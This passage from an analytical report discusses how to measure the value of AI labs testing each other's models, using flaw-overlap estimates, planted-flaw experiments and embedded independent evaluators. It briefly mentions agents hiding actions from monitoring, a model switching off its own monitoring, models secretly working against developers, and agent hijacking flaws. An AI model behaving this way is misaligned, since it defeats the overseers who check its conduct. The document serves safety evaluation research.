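If B made the repair before A's report arrived, the claim is false, but a later date proves little by itself. A check like this, which can disprove a claim but does little to confirm it, is called a hoop test.

| Dated record | Supports the claim | Counts against it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| B's list of known flaws | The flaw first appears after A's report | The flaw appears before A's report |
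| B's earlier test results | B's tests missed the flaw | One of B's tests had already caught it |
| B's work plan before the report | No repair planned | A repair planned for the same month |
| The repair itself | B used A's examples or cited A's report | B had begun the repair before the report |
| Tests before and after the repair | A's examples work before it and fail after it | A's examples had stopped working after an earlier update |
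| Public sources | Nobody had described the flaw | A paper or a user had described it days earlier |

AI companies have published a few cases that come close to this standard, though none involves a rival. OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) describes how CAISI, the US government's testing centre, found two vulnerabilities in ChatGPT Agent, which operates a computer for its user. An attacker could have used them to take over the computer during a session and impersonate the user on other websites. OpenAI names the finder and the product, describes the flaws, and says they were novel. Neither company published this much detail after the mutual testing in 2025.

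In another case, the non-profits METR and Redwood Research each sent one researcher to examine how OpenAI monitors its AI agents. They found a trick that agents could have used to hide hundreds of actions from the monitoring system, according to The Straits Times' *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI’s AI monitoring system in pilot review*. OpenAI told them that it had patched every vulnerability that affected its working safeguards, but they had not checked the patches. OpenAI was also expanding the system, so an evaluator would want to check whether its expansion plans from before the review began on July 21, 2026 already included a repair. If they did, the reviewers added less than it appears.

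Recommendations are easier to trace than flaws. Before OpenAI released gpt-oss-120b, a model that anyone can download and modify, METR (2025) reviewed the company's experiments on whether someone could retrain it to be dangerous. METR made 17 recommendations to OpenAI's researchers and its Safety Advisory Group. An evaluator with access to OpenAI's files could sort the recommendations into those OpenAI had already planned to follow, those it followed only because of METR, and those it rejected.

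Even a well-documented case shows only that lab A's report led lab B to repair a flaw. Lab B might have found the same flaw on its own a week later. To estimate the added value, the evaluator still has to estimate how much sooner lab B repaired the flaw because of the report.

### Estimating how many flaws nobody has found

Records also can't reveal flaws that both labs missed, but the overlap between the labs' lists gives a rough idea of how many there are, as it did for the two vendors of threat feeds. Ecologists use the same method to estimate how many fish live in a lake from the overlap between two catches.

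In the two-lab example, working separately, B found 20 of A's 40 flaws. If it also found half of all the others, its 35 flaws are half of the total. In general,

estimated total = (A's flaws × B's flaws) / flaws on both lists = 40 × 35 / 20 = 70

The labs know of 55 of these flaws, so about 15 remain undiscovered. With numbers this small, chance can shift the estimate a lot. A standard calculation gives a 95% range of roughly 56 to 83 for the total, or 1 to 28 undiscovered flaws.

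The estimate assumes that finding a flaw at A makes it no more likely that B finds it too. That will rarely be true of AI labs, which read the same papers and often start from the same published jailbreaks. Suppose the models really share 120 flaws, of which 40 are easy to find with the usual methods and 80 are hard:

| | Easy flaws | Hard flaws | All flaws |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| True number | 40 | 80 | 120 |
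| A finds | 30 | 10 | 40 |
| B finds | 25 | 10 | 35 |
| Expected on both lists | 18.75 | 1.25 | 20 |
| Estimated total | 40 | 80 | 70 |

The lists look the same as before, and the formula again gives 70. But 65 flaws remain undiscovered, more than four times as many as the labs think. Both labs keep finding the easy flaws, so their lists overlap heavily, which makes it seem that they have found nearly everything.

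Applying the formula separately to easy and hard flaws gives the right answer, 40 + 80 = 120. But the labs would need to know which flaws were hard, and an overlap of one or two hard flaws is too small for a reliable estimate. If neither lab has a method that could find a certain kind of flaw, no formula will reveal it. A third tester with different methods would help more, because the labs could check whether she mostly finds flaws they already know about.

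As with the threat feeds, the formula can also overestimate. It will give far too high a total if A and B search different areas, or if they count one flaw twice because they describe it in different words. The estimate is meaningful only if both labs search the same areas independently and finish their lists before comparing them.

### Experiments the labs could run

A lab could settle many arguments about who knew what by recording what it knows before it reads its partner's report. It would give an outside organisation a dated list of the flaws it knows about, the repairs it has planned and the tests it intends to run. It would also predict how many new flaws it will find by itself in the next three months. This takes a few days of work, and if OpenAI and Anthropic had done it in 2025, everyone could now tell which findings were new.

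Business Standard reports that in November 2026 Anthropic urged developers to distinguish tests that only observe a model's behaviour from tests of whether a particular change caused that behaviour. The same distinction applies to a joint programme, some parts of which would be easy to test by experiment.

#### Planting flaws

Labs could plant flaws in unreleased copies of a model. Because they know how many flaws they planted, they can measure what share the testers find. If testers find 12 of 20 planted flaws and 30 real ones, there are probably about 50 real flaws in total, provided that the planted ones are equally hard to find. Engineers can only plant the kinds of flaws they can imagine, so the planted ones may well be easier to find, in which case the true number would be higher.

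Planted flaws are more useful for comparing ways of working. Suppose labs A and B make 12 copies of a model, each with different planted flaws, and assign each copy a pair of testers, one from each lab. Six pairs, chosen at random, work together for a week. In the other six, the testers work separately for a week and then combine their lists. Every copy gets the same number of working hours, so any difference in the number of flaws found comes from working together or from chance. If the separate pairs find more, the labs would do better to exchange lists and skip most meetings.

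#### Sharing minor findings in random order

The labs could also test the effect of sharing findings. Suppose lab A has found 60 minor flaws in lab B's model. An outside organisation picks 30 at random for A to report immediately and holds back the rest for 60 days. On day 60, it tests B's model for all 60 flaws, and B then receives the remaining 30 findings. If B has repaired 24 of the shared flaws and 9 of the others, the repair rate was 80% with sharing and 30% without it. With this many findings, the true increase from sharing is probably between 28 and 72 percentage points.

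Two things could distort the result. When B repairs one flaw, it may also repair a similar one that A hasn't reported yet, which would make sharing look less useful than it is. A could avoid this by grouping related findings and sending each group together. The opposite problem is harder to solve. If B knows that more findings will arrive on day 60, it may search less thoroughly until then and repair fewer of the withheld flaws than it would have without the programme. The evaluation would then overstate the benefit of sharing.

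A better estimate of the programme's value can't justify withholding a report of a severe flaw. If a trick makes a model explain how to culture a dangerous virus, for example, every day of delay puts people at risk. Someone who doesn't work for either lab should therefore rate the findings before the draw and send all the serious ones immediately.

The ratings can also be wrong. CAISI at first thought the two flaws in ChatGPT Agent were useless to attackers because other protections blocked their use. It later combined them with a way of hijacking the agent, and the attack worked about half the time. A should therefore keep examining any findings it holds back and immediately send any that start to look dangerous.

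For severe flaws, B could repair the released model on the day the warning arrives and keep an unrepaired copy in isolation, so that the test adds no risk for anyone outside the lab. A few of B's testers who haven't seen the warning would continue testing that copy. If they find the flaw after 40 days, the warning probably came about 40 days early. This takes good testers away from other work for weeks, so it would make sense for only a few flaws a year.

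### Few labs, rare disasters and secret data

None of these experiments would show whether joining a programme makes a whole company safer. Suppose six labs drew lots to test this, with three joining and three staying out. There are 20 ways to choose three labs out of six, so even the clearest possible result, with all three members improving more than every non-member, would occur by chance one time in 20. A less clear result would be very weak evidence. The experiments above avoid this problem by comparing flaws or copies of a model, of which there can be dozens, but they can't detect a company's decision to cut its safety budget after joining.

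Safety budgets are still worth recording. If a lab shows an outside evaluator its safety staffing plan before it joins the programme and its actual staffing a year later, the evaluator can see whether the lab cut back, but can't be sure that the programme was the reason.

Labs outside a programme also read its published results, so they make a poor comparison group. Difference-in-differences studies of research consortia have the same problem. An evaluator can still measure how many flaws an independent tester finds in all frontier models, including those of non-members. If outside labs start repairing a flaw soon after members publish it, the timing would help show how far the benefits have spread. The total effect on the industry would remain a matter of judgement, because there is no unaffected AI industry to compare it with.

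Disasters are too rare for evaluators to judge a joint programme by counting them. Even if the programme halved each lab's annual risk of a disaster from 2% to 1%, researchers would need about 2,300 lab-years with the programme and as many without it to have a good chance of detecting the difference statistically. Six labs would need nearly 400 years to provide the lab-years with the programme.

Smaller incidents are far more common. California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, has sued OpenAI and, according to ITPro, claims that the attack on Hugging Face was one of 80 incidents that showed a "loss of control". An evaluator could track the number of such incidents each year, but the count also depends on how closely a company looks for them.

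OpenAI has tested its monitoring against recorded and simulated incidents, and results like these could be used to correct the number of reported incidents for those that monitoring misses. Suppose a lab's monitoring catches half of the simulated incidents in one year and 80% in the next, while the number of real incidents it catches rises from 50 to 64. Reported incidents have risen by 28%, but the estimated true number has fallen from 100 to 80. This correction works only if simulated incidents are about as hard to catch as real ones. Nobody knows how closely small incidents are related to catastrophes, so a fall in small incidents is encouraging but doesn't prove that the risk of catastrophe has fallen.

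Secrecy hinders every stage of the evaluation because the most informative records are the ones companies least want to share. An outside organisation could hold the records and publish only totals. Some evaluators already have systems for this. METR (2026) sorts sensitive information into six levels of confidentiality and limits access even among its own staff at the strictest level. But an attacker who broke into such an archive would find unrepaired flaws in several companies' models. The archive should therefore receive details of a severe flaw only after every affected lab has repaired it, along with a dated digital fingerprint of the original report to prove when it existed.

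### Independent evaluators inside the labs

Labs could also give the same money and access to independent evaluators. OpenAI has let outsiders test early versions of its models since GPT-4, but until recently these testers mostly worked outside the company and studied finished or nearly finished models. In the summer of 2026, OpenAI let researchers from METR and Redwood work on its premises, and that autumn both OpenAI and Anthropic announced new agreements with evaluators.

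On November 16, OpenAI signed agreements with Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire, which all study how AI models behave and why. Anthropic had announced its own arrangements with METR and SecureBio a month earlier, as CNA reported in *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*. The details of OpenAI's agreements below come mostly from the companies' statements, which the blogger thezvi quotes at length in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*.

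| Evaluator and lab | Task | Access and publication |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Apollo Research at OpenAI | Finding out whether models could secretly work against their developers, and whether OpenAI would notice | Six people for four months, two public reports, OpenAI can redact confidential evidence |
| METR at OpenAI | Looking for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run (training that rewards a model for succeeding at tasks) | Saved versions of the model and monitoring records from that run, METR sets its own priorities within it |
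| Transluce at OpenAI | Judging the quality of OpenAI's own alignment tests | Six weeks, and about eight more planned for early 2027, no publishing about models used only inside OpenAI |
| Goodfire at OpenAI | Examining models' inner workings to monitor and debug training | Mainly for OpenAI's researchers, with some findings published |
| METR at Anthropic | Assessing risks, incidents and safety practices | Six people with access close to an employee's, no veto on findings, narrow redactions that METR can dispute in public |
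| SecureBio at Anthropic | Reviewing the chemical and biological weapons chapter of a risk report | Narrow scope, needs Anthropic's approval to publish |

OpenAI also expects METR to examine its monitoring again, but they have yet to agree on the scope.

Apollo's agreement with OpenAI shows how much a lab can share and still keep control. Apollo can examine code, training data and unfinished versions of models, but only for the models, periods and questions that OpenAI has agreed to, according to Infobae's *OpenAI incorporará investigadores externos* (2026). OpenAI chooses which employees Apollo can talk to and can withhold information for security reasons or to protect trade secrets, though not just because the information is unfavourable. If Apollo learns something from an employee that it can't confirm independently, it needs a formal statement from OpenAI before publishing. OpenAI can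 refuse to give one, but Apollo can then report the refusal.

Sam Altman promised in September that evaluators would get the same kind of access as employees. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) argues that OpenAI's agreements with the four evaluators fall well short of that, and that a truly independent investigation would not let OpenAI decide so much of what they see. thezvi agrees about the access but welcomes the agreements as a first step. He also notes that none of the evaluators will check whether OpenAI follows its own safety rules. METR's work at Anthropic does cover that company's practices.

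Evaluators depend on labs for access, which may make them less critical than they would like to be. After investigating the Hugging Face attack, METR and Redwood said they had worried about discouraging other developers from inviting outsiders in after serious incidents. This concern influenced some of their decisions about drafting and redacting the report, according to The Indian Express' *Behind AI industry’s call for independent reviews*. They still stood by their conclusions. METR accepts no payment for its work with AI companies, but it uses access and computing credits that they provide.

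### What a competitor's team could find

A competitor's team is unlikely to see as much as these independent evaluators do. In 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic tested each other's finished models through the same kind of connection that customers use. They would be very unlikely to let a rival read their training data or sit in on meetings, because they already worry that evaluators will take secrets to competitors. According to Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic*, Anthropic won't show even METR how its models are built, partly because evaluators may also work for other companies. A rival would therefore almost certainly miss a flaw that shows up only in training records, which an independent evaluator might find.

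The Frontier Model Forum distinguishes outside assessments that check whether a developer ran its own tests properly from those that apply independent methods. A rival can apply independent methods with ordinary access to the model. Checking the developer's own tests requires reading its internal records, so an assessor that doesn't compete with the developer is better suited to that work.

Engineers at a competing lab such as Anthropic have trained frontier models themselves and have seen failures that no outsider knows about. If one of Anthropic's unreleased models learned to switch off its own monitoring, its engineers would know to look for the same behaviour in OpenAI's models. An outside evaluator might not think of it. But Anthropic could also describe the failure in a page of text or turn it into a test for METR to run at every lab. Having its own engineers test OpenAI's models adds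 something only when their knowledge is hard to write down, such as a feel for which odd results are worth following up.

A large lab can also provide more staff and computing power. METR and Redwood had so much material to read after the Hugging Face attack that they handed much of the analysis to AI agents, whose work they considered less reliable than a person's. Twenty engineers from Anthropic could have read more of it, but they would have had to stop working on Anthropic's own safety, and OpenAI would have had to let them read the material.

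Competition also affects how a lab reports its results when it tests a rival. The lab may speak more bluntly because it doesn't depend on the rival's goodwill for its income or its reputation as a tester, but it also gains customers if the rival looks unsafe. If the testing is mutual, each lab may go easy on the other in the hope of the same treatment.

Independent evaluators may not be able to pass on what they learn, a weakness that joint work could remedy. METR's team at Anthropic can't share its work even with METR colleagues who collaborate with Anthropic on other projects. The companies have also discussed banning evaluators from working inside two labs at once. So if METR found a flaw at Anthropic that OpenAI's models probably shared, it might need Anthropic's permission to warn OpenAI. These restrictions would prevent much of the reporting in the two-lab example, where the outside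 tester told both labs everything. A clause that let evaluators send urgent warnings to any affected lab would fix this without giving a competitor's team access to the model.

Planting flaws in a model would allow a direct comparison between a rival lab's testers and other testers. Suppose a lab plants 40 flaws in a copy of its model and gives its own staff, an independent evaluator and a rival's team the same access and the same number of working days. The lab's staff find 24. The rival finds seven that they missed, and the evaluator finds eight that they missed, including five of the rival's seven. The rival's team would then find seven extra flaws at a lab with no outside testing, but only two at a lab that already had the evaluator. The lab should next give the evaluator a second round of the same length. If the evaluator found more than two further flaws, the extra days would be better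 spent on the evaluator than on the rival.
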